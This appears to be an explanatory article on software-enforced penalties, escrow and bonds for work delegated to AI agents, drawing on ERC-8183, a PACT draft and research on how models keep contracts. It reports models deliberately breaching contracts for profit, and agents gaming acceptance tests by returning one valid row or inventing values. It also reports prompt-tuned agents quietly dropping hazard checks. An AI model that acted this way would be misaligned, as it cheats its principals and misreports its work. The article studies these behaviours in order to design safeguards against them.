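# Programmed penalties for AI agents: enforcing delegated work and preventing gaming of the terms

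## How a programmed penalty works

A programmed penalty is a contract term that software enforces. When work delegated to an AI agent, such as cleaning a dataset or fixing code, fails a test that both sides accepted beforehand, a program moves money away from the agent's side without a court order or the loser's consent. The *principal* is the person, firm or other AI agent that delegates the work and pays for it. The *agent* is the AI system that does the work, and the *operator* is the person or firm that runs the agent and owns the money the agent can lose. Most of the field still consists of proposals. Programs that hold back a payment until someone approves the work already run on live networks, in limited use. A fuller arrangement, in which the agent's side also puts down a deposit it can forfeit, has a detailed specification, described below, but no known users.

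A penalty is needed because the principal sees the result but rarely the effort behind it. An operator can send the job to a cheaper model, or stop at the first plausible output, and keep the savings on computing. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as delegation to someone whose motivations do not match the principal's. According to the paper, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. If so, the mismatch comes mainly from the operator's incentive to cut costs and from agents that pursue a badly written objective too literally.

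Ratings are a familiar way to discourage cheating, but they depend on the operator caring about its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good record attracts more work. At any point, the operator can keep earning from that record, which takes effort, or cheat once for a large gain and start again from a worse position. The threat of a bad rating is much weaker when a new identity is easy to get. One operator can also run many apparently separate identities, known as Sybil identities. A deposit works even on an operator that doesn't care about its reputation, because someone else holds the money before the work begins.

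### The parties and the money

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) gives a worked example of a contract for a data transformation, in which the agent takes in one set of records and returns another in an agreed format. The price is 180 USDC, digital tokens that their issuer redeems for one US dollar each.

Besides the principal and the agent's side, a programmed penalty involves a settlement service and a verifier. The *settlement service* holds all the funds and applies the payment rules. It can be a company or a *smart contract*, which is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds funds and moves them when coded conditions are met. The *verifier* runs the *acceptance test*, the set of checks that delivered work must pass, and reports the result. Sharma bars the settlement service from acting as verifier on a contract it settles and requires the verifier to be independent of both the principal and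 the agent. A *challenger* is anyone who later submits evidence that work was bad despite passing the test.

The contract involves three separate deposits.

| Deposit | Amount | Who pays it in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | 180.00 USDC | Principal | The price, locked until the contract's terms decide who receives it |
| Bond | 18.00 USDC | Agent's side | Collateral that the agent's side can lose |
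| Verification fund | 0.50 USDC | Agent's side | Pays for checking, and for the costs of a successful challenger |

*Restitution* is money paid from the bond to the principal to cover a loss. Sharma added the small third deposit to fix a fault in the first version of the scheme, which reimbursed challengers out of the bond. If proving fraud requires redoing the whole job, the proof costs about as much as the job did, roughly ten times a bond of this size. Running a fixed acceptance test costs far less. The 0.50 is less than a third of one per cent of the price.

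### One contract from signature to settlement

The principal and the agent's side first sign the same contract file. It names the four parties, the price, and a deadline of 14 November 2026, and states how much each side can owe if the work fails. It also contains separate hashes of the task description and the acceptance test. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Sharma's first version recorded only the test's web address. Sharma notes that after signing, a principal only had to overwrite the file at that address with a harsher test and run it to collect the bond while keeping the work.

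Before locking any money, the settlement service compares the bond with the *detection probability* (*q*). This is the chance that bad work is found, proven and ruled on while the money can still be recovered. By Sharma's formula, an 18 USDC bond on a 180 USDC job deters cheating only if *q* is about 91 per cent or higher. In this contract the verifier checks every delivery before payment, which Sharma counts as a *q* of 1. Once both signatures and the deposits are in, the contract's state changes from "proposed" to "funded".

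The agent then works and submits a signed delivery record. The record contains a hash of the output, a hash of the input the agent used, and the evidence the test requires. The settlement service checks only the record's form. If the evidence is missing, it treats the delivery as a failure, since otherwise the easiest way to cheat would be to send nothing anyone could check. If the form is right, the state becomes "delivered". If the deadline passes with no proper delivery, the contract ends as "abandoned" and the 180 goes back to the principal.

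Next the verifier runs the acceptance test and signs a verdict. If the work fails, the contract enters the "disputed" state. The principal gets the 180 back, and the settlement service applies the rules for the bond, which put restitution ahead of any reward to a challenger. The contract then ends as "settled". The draft is inconsistent about whether the principal can also claim the 18. The example contract limits restitution to money already released, and none has been released yet. Read literally, this means the principal recovers the price but has no claim on the 18, and the same would hold after an abandoned job. However, a sample record elsewhere in the draft shows 18 restituted and nothing settled, which suggests that the principal can claim it.

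A pass immediately releases the 180 USDC to the agent's side, and the state becomes "releasing". The one-hour *challenge window* opens only then. While it is open, anyone, including the principal, may submit results showing that the delivery fails the agreed test. An independent party evaluates the challenge, the contract allows up to a day for the dispute, and a new verdict replaces the old one. Because the price has already left escrow, the principal can recover money only from the bond, which limits it to at most 18 of the 180 USDC it paid. If it finds the fault after the window closes, it recovers nothing under the contract, though Sharma notes that the scheme doesn't affect remedies outside it, such as a lawsuit.

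If the hour passes without incident and any subcontracts have also finished, the contract becomes "final", and the agent's side gets back its 18 and the verification fund. The settlement service signs a record of every outcome, and the record doesn't need the losing party's signature. The first version did require it, so an agent's side that had forfeited its bond could refuse to sign and keep a clean history.

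### Why someone has to report the result

A smart contract can act on what its own blockchain records, such as balances, signatures, stored values and the time. The transformed dataset is on a server outside the blockchain, so a person or program has to examine it and send the blockchain a message reporting the result.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for job escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. When the agent finishes, it submits a 32-byte reference, such as a hash of the finished file. The smart contract stores the reference but cannot check whether the file holds ten million correct records or random characters. It releases payment when one designated address calls the function "complete" and issues a refund when the same address calls "reject".

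In some cases, a smart contract can check the work directly. If the product is a blockchain asset, the contract can check that the asset was delivered. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an agent that converts one token into another and must deposit the new tokens before it can submit the job. Some computations also allow a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly and which the contract can check without seeing the data. But the proof covers only the computation specified in the contract, and that specification may not have described what the principal wanted very well.

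For most delegated work, the program acts on a report about the work. It transfers the money whether the report is true or false, and Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious verifier can approve or reject submitted work arbitrarily.

### Where the idea came from

The parts of a programmed penalty are older than AI agents. Commercial contracts have long set a fixed sum payable for late or defective work, and courts in many countries reduce the sum or refuse to enforce the clause when the sum is out of proportion. Proof-of-stake blockchains automated the collection. Their validators, who confirm transactions, lock up coins, and the protocol takes some of the coins if a validator signs two contradictory statements. Automatically taking a bond this way is usually called *slashing*. This offence suits automation unusually well because the protocol can check the two signatures as proof, whereas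 a badly cleaned dataset provides no such proof. Fines for outsourced computation are closer to the case of AI agents. Sharma credits a 2008 paper by Mira Belenkiy and colleagues, "Incentivizing Outsourced Computation", with a scheme in which the contractor pays the fine beforehand as a deposit, and traces the arithmetic of deterrence through the law-and-economics literature back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Sharma claims to add only one term, which covers money that leaves escrow before the checking is over.

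### The current proposals

Penalties were a late addition to the tools for trade between agents. Gatta and colleagues date x402, which lets software pay for services over the web, to May 2025, and ERC-8004, a set of registries for agents' identities and reputations, to August 2025. ERC-8183 added job escrow in February 2026. By then an agent could pay, be paid and carry a public record, but it could still deliver wrong work without owing anyone anything.

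The same month, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the broadest case for automated penalties when they proposed a framework for delegation among AI agents and people. Under this framework, before any contract exists, a principal should divide a task into parts whose outcomes someone can check precisely, and keep dividing any part that is too subjective or too costly to verify. Agents then bid for the parts. Each match becomes a smart contract that specifies performance requirements, a method of verification, and automated penalties for breach.

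Under the proposal, the terms must protect the agent's side as rigorously as the principal, with compensation if the principal cancels and a right to renegotiate when outside events change the job. The agent's side puts up a deposit, and the work is presumed good unless the principal contests it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the smart contract releases or slashes the deposit accordingly. An error that surfaces after the period ends costs the agent no money but lowers its reputation score.

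The framework could include penalties other than a lost deposit. If an agent defaults and the principal has to auction the task again, the defaulting side might pay the difference in price. A contract could also name a backup agent and transfer the task and the payment to it when the first agent misses a checkpoint. Tomašev and colleagues offer all of this as a design to inform protocol writers, and leave them to set the hard quantities, such as the size of the deposit and the length of the dispute period.

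ERC-8183 is much narrower, and people have deployed it. Crapis and colleagues define three roles: the client (the principal), the provider (the agent's side) and the evaluator (the verifier), which may be the client itself. A job has six possible states. It begins as Open, while the parties settle the price. It becomes Funded when the client pays the price into escrow, after which the client can no longer withdraw the money at will. It becomes Submitted when the provider hands in its reference, and only the evaluator can then approve or reject it. The other three states end the job. The provider gets the money if the job is Completed, and the client gets it back if the job is Rejected or Expired. A job expires if the deadline passes without a decision, even if the provider has submitted work.

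The core ERC-8183 standard requires no bond from the provider, so at worst the agent's side works for nothing. It also has no dispute process, so a rejection is final. A developer who wants a deposit has to add one, most naturally through a "hook", an optional contract that runs before and after each step of the job. Whether ERC-8183 counts as a programmed penalty depends partly on how the term is defined, because the core standard automates withholding pay rather than taking a deposit. If an operator spent almost nothing on a bad delivery, withholding pay causes it almost no loss.

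The text of ERC-8183 dates from 25 February 2026 and was still labeled "Draft" on 24 November 2026. In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found limited use on blockchains as of early 2026, with deployment specific to Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating and trading AI agents whose staff co-wrote the standard. They also cite the figure used to motivate the standard, more than 3 million dollars in transactions between agents on that platform without escrow or verification, but caution that nobody has audited it. World Chain, a blockchain, announced in March 2026 that it was adopting the standard, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, though such an announcement is little evidence of how many jobs anyone runs. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a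 developer described an evaluator contract on a test network, where the coins have no value. The contract did not yet require staking and had not yet had an outside audit.

PACT adds the missing bond but is the least tried of the proposals. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. Anyone can submit one, and submission implies no endorsement. Sharma, who lists no affiliation, published the first version on 27 July 2026. In that version, the escrow paid the agent's side on delivery, before any check, and challengers were expected to catch bad work afterwards. In the second version, dated 4 September 2026, Sharma put the check before payment and acknowledged many faults in the first. The first version had no rule for returning the price if the agent never delivered, so the money could stay locked in escrow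 forever. It also had no rule for returning the bond to an honest agent's side. A defrauded principal received nothing from a slashed bond, because the money went to the challenger and then to a neutral account.

That list may reflect a weak scheme or a careful author, but it shows how easily a set of payment rules that looks complete can omit an ordinary event such as a missed deadline. Sharma labels the draft experimental and defines success as two independently built settlement services carrying contracts through every possible ending, with different software on the two sides. So far there is reference code that runs sixty-six checks on the format of the files and the arithmetic of the example. Sharma knows of no principal, agent or settlement service that exchanges messages under the protocol. The second version, the latest found, expires on 8 March 2027 unless another replaces it.

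### Gaming, honest failure and broken code

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the written terms while defeating their purpose. Tomašev and colleagues explain that in research on AI training, the term refers to a system exploiting loopholes in its reward signal to score well in ways its designers never intended. An acceptance test in a contract gives an agent the same kind of target, but with money at stake.

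Suppose the acceptance test for the 180 USDC job requires 99 per cent of the returned rows to be valid. The input holds several million rows, but the agent correctly converts only one and returns a file containing just that row. Every returned row is valid, so the verifier correctly reports a pass and the settlement service releases the 180 USDC. The principal opens the file ten minutes later and challenges the result. But a challenge under this contract requires a failing run of the agreed test, and this file always passes. The agent's side keeps the payment and gets its bond back.

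Sharma uses this case, one correct row out of millions, to justify a rule that such a test must also measure completeness against the input. The rule prevents this exploit, but the case also shows why it is wrong to count *q* as 1 whenever the verifier checks every delivery. Work that games the test has zero chance of being detected, however often the verifier runs the test, so a larger bond would change nothing.

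A programmed penalty treats an honest failure the same as cheating, because the settlement service receives only a verdict and no account of anyone's intentions. Say the agent attempts all the rows and a fault in a conversion library corrupts 3 per cent of them. The file fails, and the agent's side faces the same consequences as a cheat would. Adequate work can also fail, perhaps because the test itself has a bug. The *false-failure rate*, written *f*, is the chance that honest, adequate work is ruled a failure. Lowering *f* can conflict with raising *q*, since a stricter test tends to fail more good work as well as more bad work.

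An attacker can also ignore the acceptance test and attack the program that holds the funds. In a reentrancy attack, for instance, the attacker's contract calls the payout function again before the first call has finished updating the balance, and so withdraws the same money twice. Tomašev and colleagues list such attacks under "protocol exploitation", separately from returning corrupted data or manipulating an AI verifier. Crapis and colleagues require a guard against reentrancy in every function that transfers tokens. A code audit can find this kind of flaw, but it would find nothing wrong with the contract that paid 180 USDC for one row, because that program ran as its author intended.

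## Deciding whether a penalty can change the agent's work

When a settlement service slashes a bond, the operator loses the money, not the AI model that did the work. A model owns no money, and the copy that did the job has often stopped running before the verdict. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) concludes that sanctions on the agent itself don't apply, because operators typically start a language-model agent for one task and then discard it.

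A penalty can improve the work only if it influences a decision that affects quality. The operator might respond to the risk by using a better model or buying more computation. The model might read the contract terms and take them into account while it works. Or a developer might use penalties in training so that later versions of the model behave differently. Researchers have tested parts of all three in simulations, but none of these experiments automatically took an operator's money after a failed test, so the evidence for programmed penalties is still indirect.

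### The operator's choice of model and effort

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an operator that has a cheap language model and an expensive one. The operator decides which to run and how many tokens to buy. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and the operator pays for each one. The principal sees neither choice, only the quality of the result, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Accuracy $q$ rises with the number of tokens $x$, quickly at first and then more slowly:

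$$q_m(x) = M_m\left(1 - e^{-k_m x}\right)$$

Here $M_m$ is the ceiling that model $m$ approaches with unlimited tokens, and $k_m$ sets how fast it approaches that ceiling. Real models also use some tokens before they can answer anything, and the full version of the formal model includes these as a fixed number.

The principal offers a linear contract, under which the operator receives a fixed share $\alpha$ of the value of the output. If each token costs $c_m$, the operator's profit is

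$$U = \alpha\, q_m(x) - c_m x$$

With either model, the operator keeps buying tokens until the next one would cost more than the operator's share of the value of the extra accuracy. If the share is very small, even the first token isn't worth buying. As the share grows, the expensive model becomes more profitable relative to the cheap one, because its higher maximum accuracy leaves more value to share. Eventually it earns the operator more than the cheap model does, and the operator switches to it.

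The switch is sudden in one pairing, which uses two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The small model's accuracy has a ceiling of 50 per cent and the large one's 82 per cent, and in the experiment the large one costs four times as much per token. The operator is predicted to switch to the large model when its share reaches 36.7 per cent. By the fitted curves, raising the share from 14 to 36 per cent lifts accuracy only from about 43 to 47 per cent, because the operator buys more tokens for the small model. A slightly higher share then takes accuracy to about 70 per cent. The principal does best by paying just enough to trigger the switch. If it pays a little less, it gives up a third of the value and still gets the small model.

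To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves for six small models that anyone can download, using 2,962 MATH problems and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A learning algorithm then took the operator's place and, without knowing the fitted values, had to find the best model and token budget by trial and error over 2,000 rounds. In the Llama pairing, it learned to switch at a share of 40.9 per cent instead of the predicted 36.7. Across the pairings with a predicted switch, the learned share was typically within 10 to 15 per cent of the prediction. A second algorithm, which played the principal on MATH only, also settled near the predicted best share.

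This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers gave the operator's algorithm inputs that already had the mathematical form of their theory, and in most pairings they set the expensive model's price so that a switch would occur. They also put larger language models in the operator's place and gave them the prices and a log of recent results. These models moved towards the expensive option as the share rose, but less sharply, and they bought too few tokens.

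In some pairings, no share can make the operator switch models. With the small Llama and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the predicted switching share was 133 per cent on MATH and 693 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so the principal would have to pay more than the work was worth. In other pairings, the better model was so efficient that the operator would use it at any share that made the job worth doing. The strength of the incentive decides which model runs only in pairings between these extremes.

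Sreenivas and Larson study a reward, but their result also applies to penalties that grow with the shortfall. They show that a fixed payment doesn't affect the operator's choice, because the operator receives the payment whatever it chooses. A fixed price with a deduction for each missing point of accuracy therefore creates the same incentive as paying that amount for each point achieved. A bond allows deductions to continue after they have used up the price. Many programmed penalties instead use a single pass mark, which gives the operator a reason to reach the mark but not to exceed it. Sreenivas and Larson don't test that case.

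### Incentives written into the prompt

An operator often leaves decisions to the model, so the contract terms may also affect its choices when it reads them. The crudest approach is to threaten the model. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 3*, added threats and promised tips to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither generally changed accuracy significantly. The models they used are now old, but a model of any age gains nothing by answering a multiple-choice question badly. Repeating the test on newer models therefore wouldn't show whether a threat can stop a model from doing worse work for its own gain.

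In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) has models play a game for rewards. Each of two agents chooses among options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer an easy question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to look up the hazard for its partner. In the version that isolates incentives, the partner is scripted and a lookup always leads to a team success worth 1.0, of which the agent gets a stated share. The agent therefore gains by looking up the hazard only when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, it breaks even at a share of 45 per cent.

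Three of the five models in this test switched close to the break-even point. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 1.3 percentage points, Nemotron-3 Ultra by 2.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 by 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the hazard when the share was just below break-even and always did when it was just above. The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, looked up the hazard more than half the time at every combination Malenfant tried. Fable 5 did so in 97.9 per cent of the cases where it lost by helping, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasoning, Fable 5 sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

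But when Fable 5 had to play the whole game without a scripted partner, it was very sensitive to cost. It looked up the hazard 55.6 per cent of the time when doing so was free and 5.6 per cent of the time when the fee was 0.15. The same model can apparently ignore a private cost in one setting and respond strongly in another, so anyone who wants to know whether a penalty clause will influence a model would have to test the model on that kind of contract.

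### ContractSim: contracts without enforcement

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep contracts over time, using ContractSim, a simulation of an eleven-week catering contract. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers dishes in even-numbered weeks. Depending on the version, ingredient prices can change, stock can spoil and orders can arrive short, and only the supplier sees this. Once the contract is agreed, the two sides can't talk or renegotiate.

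The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, prompting each to maximise its own utility. The customer's utility is the value of the dishes plus any unspent money, and the supplier's is profit. To test contract-keeping separately from negotiation, they generated 180 contracts and had each model carry them out in both roles against scripted partners. One partner kept the contract until the model broke it, one kept it regardless, and one never performed. There were 4,860 games, including those between scripted players.

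The table shows how often each model broke the contract first when its partner would have kept it, and how many of those breaches were deliberate, meaning the model knowingly underperformed for profit.

| Model | Broke contract as customer | Deliberate | Broke contract as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
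| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

The figures for deliberate breach are preliminary. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the breaches in a single pass by reading the agents' reasoning, and 63 of the breaches GPT-5.6 Sol committed as customer had no usable reasoning.

When GPT-5.6 Sol was the customer, it typically paid until the last delivery had arrived and then withheld the final payment. By then, its partner had nothing left to withhold in return. Escrow would prevent this breach because the customer's money would already be locked. It would not stop a supplier from delivering too little, but a bond or withheld payment could deter that.

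In the versions with random events, the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, even though the researchers varied the chance that a competent supplier could fulfil the contract from 55 to 95 per cent. The description of the job did seem to matter. In the least predictable version of the game, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32 per cent of eligible games when the job was described as catering and in 57 per cent when it was described as AI hosting.

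Two additions to the prompt greatly reduced the rate of breach, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. One was an instruction to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead to avoid being forced into it. The other told the model that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts if it broke this one. General advice to plan ahead under uncertainty had no significant effect. Breaching less also lowered the players' utility. With both additions, the customers' utility fell towards that of a scripted player that keeps its contracts, and the suppliers' utility ended up well below that benchmark.

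ContractSim's contracts were not self-executing. At worst, a model that broke one lost its partner's future business. The experiment therefore measures how often models break contracts when they gain by it, which shows the need for enforcement but not the effect of an automatic fine. Breaches fell when models were warned of a consequence for future contracts, but they also fell with the plain instruction, which described no consequence. The models may have been following directions in both cases, so the warning's effect is weak evidence of how they would respond to a fine.

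The operator decides whether to tell the model in its prompt to keep its contracts, and may prefer not to. As customer, GPT-5.6 Sol finished each game about 22 dollars better off than the scripted player that kept its contracts, which averaged about 344 dollars. An operator who gains from breaches has little reason to prevent them unless it also pays for them. The most plausible way for a fine to influence a model may therefore be through an operator who fears the loss and tells the model to keep the contract. The experiments support the idea that this instruction affects the model, but they don't test whether a fine would lead an operator to give it.

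### Putting penalties into training

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. A penalty that takes away reward can therefore change the agent's own behavior. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree on binding transfers of reward before they acted. For example, an agent that overused a shared resource could owe some of its reward to the others. They proved that if the agents can see everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, the stable outcomes are those with the highest total reward. They also tested these contracts in small simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

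Research has since moved on to language models. Sajja and colleagues place *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde and colleagues, in the same tradition of contracts as conditional transfers of reward. They also cite 2026 work by Wyse and colleagues on self-executing contracts. But unlike the agents in the 2022 simulations, a commercial agent usually runs on a model that its operator rents from a developer, and slashing a bond doesn't change that model unless someone uses the result to retrain it.

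An operator can still adjust its own prompts according to what earns money, but the new prompts may fail when the task changes, as they did in Malenfant's game. Malenfant used GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's prompt based on the scores of earlier attempts. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of lookups fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the practice games, where the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. The success rate fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. With its original prompt, the model succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time with the pattern removed and 100 per cent with it reversed.

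An operator who based penalties on the practice games would have seen the penalties disappear, with no sign that its agent had stopped doing the checks. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, builds groups of games that look identical but hide different hazards, and rewards a lookup only if it improves the result in every game in the group. All five models tested with CREDIT kept looking things up when the pattern changed, though the smaller ones often failed to use the information.

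Rewards and penalties may also have little effect on an agent that hardly ever takes the right action. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, almost never completed the game at first. Training on worked examples raised its team success from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent, while reward-based training alone left it near its starting point. One likely reason is that the model took the right action so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward.

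### When the agent can't do the work

A fine can't make an agent do a task beyond its ability. In Sreenivas and Larson's data, the small Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro tops out at 22 per cent, even with extra tokens. If a contract required 60 per cent, an operator with only that model would fail however large the bond was. The operator could avoid the penalty only by getting a better model or refusing the job.

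Refusal is useful to the principal because a penalty can then keep out operators who expect to fail. But this depends on good judgement by whoever accepts the job, and ContractSim gives some reason to worry about operators leaving that to a model. In the negotiation part of the experiment, models reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, and 15.1 per cent of the time they accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal. Depending on the model, between 11 and 31 per cent of suppliers' proposals weren't feasible. The final contracts contained no clauses for events such as a short delivery of ingredients, though the models were free to add them. An agent like this may sign a penalty clause without working out how likely it is to trigger it.

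The supplier results in the table also include many honest failures. About two-thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as supplier were planning failures, in which it planned to deliver but ran out of ingredients or cash, or didn't follow its plan. A fine might persuade the operator to use a model that plans better. If the operator has no such model, the fine can at most compensate the principal.

### When the fine is worth paying

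Even an agent that can do the work may decide to pay the fine. The classic study is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, or about three dollars, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres about doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

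A common explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. This is limited evidence about software, because the fine was small, the parents knew the people they were inconveniencing, and a firm that runs thousands of automated jobs may already treat a breach as an ordinary expense. It has some relevance to models, though, because Fable 5 often helped its partner at its own expense in Malenfant's game. An explicit price for not helping could conceivably weaken that tendency, but neither study tests this.

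AI agents can also weigh the cost of performing a contract against the cost of breaking it. In ContractSim, a supplier run by Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then deliberately broke the contract, reasoning that it would lose less by giving up the payment than by performing.

The same could happen with Sharma's data transformation contract, in which the price is 180 USDC and the bond is 18. Suppose the data is in far worse condition than expected, and finishing the job would take another 250 USDC of computation. An operator that cares only about money would walk away, because it would lose 70 USDC on the rest of the job by finishing, even after earning the 180, and at most the 18 USDC bond by leaving.

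That isn't always bad for the principal. It gets the 180 back, and if it also receives the 18 and this covers the cost of the delay, it is no worse off. Lawyers and economists call this an efficient breach, since forcing the operator to finish would waste money. The principal has a problem when its loss is larger than the fine. If it needs the data that day and a delay costs it 1,000 USDC, the operator can abandon the job by forfeiting a bond worth a fraction of that loss. A later section covers how large a bond has to be, given the chance of detection.

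### Hard limits

A penalty applies after a failure, while a hard limit can stop the agent during the job. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, by which time the bill was $47,000. The system had no budget or stop condition. A fine could have determined who paid, but it would not have ended the loop.

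Ye and Tan's Agent Contract is mainly a set of such limits, despite the name. It specifies the task's inputs and outputs, the tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a maximum duration, and the conditions for success and termination. An agent might get 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. If it exhausts any budget before meeting the success conditions, the software marks the contract as violated and ends it. If the agent delegates part of the job, the budgets it assigns must fit within its own. Software has to enforce these limits because asking the agent to respect them may not be enough. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets when they were only asked to stay within them.

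Four experiments tested the framework. In workflows where agents repeatedly revise their work, it cut token use by 90 per cent, with 525 times less variance. When agents delegated to other agents, none of the delegations broke the budget rule. Different contract modes traded quality against resource use. The savings partly follow from the design, since a budget reduces spending whenever the agent would otherwise exceed it, and any limit can look good against a wasteful enough baseline. The predictability matters more to a principal, because the principal knows the maximum bill in advance.

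A limit on resources doesn't ensure good work. An agent that returns one correct row out of millions stays within the limit. A limit can also make a good job fail by stopping the agent just before it finishes. If a contract includes both a limit and a penalty, it needs to specify whether the operator forfeits the bond when the limit ends the job. Otherwise, a principal that controls the limit could set it too low and collect the bond.

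### Choosing between a penalty, a limit and not delegating

A principal should first run the agent on sample tasks, with a good model and a generous budget, to find out whether it can do the job. If the agent still fails often, the principal should not delegate the job in that form, because a penalty would only change who pays for the failures.

If the agent is capable, the principal should next consider the worst damage it could do. Some damage, such as a deleted database or a large payment to the wrong account, costs more than the operator has at stake. The principal should block such actions with a hard limit. If the job requires giving the agent that power, and a person can't approve each dangerous step, the principal should not delegate the job.

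A penalty suits the remaining failures if money can compensate for the loss, a test can detect the failure, and a separate operator can improve the work by spending more on it. The penalty has to be large enough to change the operator's choice, because the operator may respond to a smaller one by buying a few extra tokens from the same cheap model. A principal that runs the agent itself would be paying the penalty to itself, so it gains nothing from one and should rely on limits and instructions.

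Many jobs need both limits on what the agent can do and a bond. For the data transformation, the principal could give the agent read-only access to the original records and cap its spending, so that a mistake can't destroy the source or run up a bill. The bond would cover missing and badly converted rows, which the operator can prevent by paying for a better model.

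## Writing acceptance tests that bad work cannot pass

A bond can cover missing and badly converted rows only if the acceptance test finds them. A weak test can also make the untested work worse, because once money depends on the test, the operator has a reason to move effort away from anything it doesn't check.

### Why a penalty changes what the operator works on

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time, a stronger incentive on the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

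Suppose an operator is willing to put 10 hours of computing time into a data transformation. It can divide them between getting the format right, which the principal tests, and getting the values right, which the principal doesn't. The data is useless unless both are good, so let its worth to the principal be the hours spent on format multiplied by the hours spent on values. With a fixed price and no penalty, the operator gains nothing by favouring either task, so it may as well split the time evenly if the principal asks. The data is then worth 5 × 5 = 25.

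Now the principal adds a penalty for format errors. Each hour moved to format lowers the expected penalty, and the operator loses nothing by neglecting the values, so it spends all 10 hours on format and the data is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Even if the penalty leads the operator to work 14 hours, the data is still worth nothing.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that in such cases the employer may do better with a weak incentive, or none. This holds only if the worker would make some effort anyway. An operator that would otherwise return an empty file needs an incentive, and the principal then has to test more of what it values.

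An acceptance test can't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete, because nobody can specify the intended behavior in every contingency. It compares these contracts to the reward functions that developers give AI systems, which also leave out things people care about. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, and the paper proposes research on AI that could draw on law and custom as people do. But a settlement service can only apply the coded rules, so an agent can skip anything the test omits without losing the bond.

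### One test, revised round by round

One example is a job to transform 1,000,000 customer records, with a price of 180 USDC and a bond of 18 USDC. In the first version of the contract, the file passes if at least 99 per cent of the returned rows fit the agreed format. The agent returns ten perfect rows and passes, as in the one-row case described earlier.

The principal responds with a row-count rule, a simple version of the completeness check that Sharma requires. An agent can easily reach a count of 1,000,000 by copying the ten rows 100,000 times, so the rule should also match every output row to a different input row.

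In the next round, the agent converts the 980,000 easy rows properly. The other 20,000 have damaged or ambiguous entries that would take longer to resolve, so the agent fills in plausible defaults, such as the most common country or the first day of the month. The file has the right number of rows and every row fits the format. The principal may be worse off than if those rows were missing, because it can't tell which values the agent invented.

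The principal therefore adds a random check against the source. The verifier picks rows at random, looks up the original records and compares the values. If a share $p$ of the rows is invented, the chance that a sample of $n$ rows contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 2 per cent of the rows are invented, a sample of 50 finds at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 200 about 98 per cent of the time. For a file this large, these odds hardly depend on the total number of rows, so checking 200 can take far less work than redoing the job. But if the agent invents only 1,000 rows, or 0.1 per cent, a sample of 200 finds one just 18 per cent of the time.

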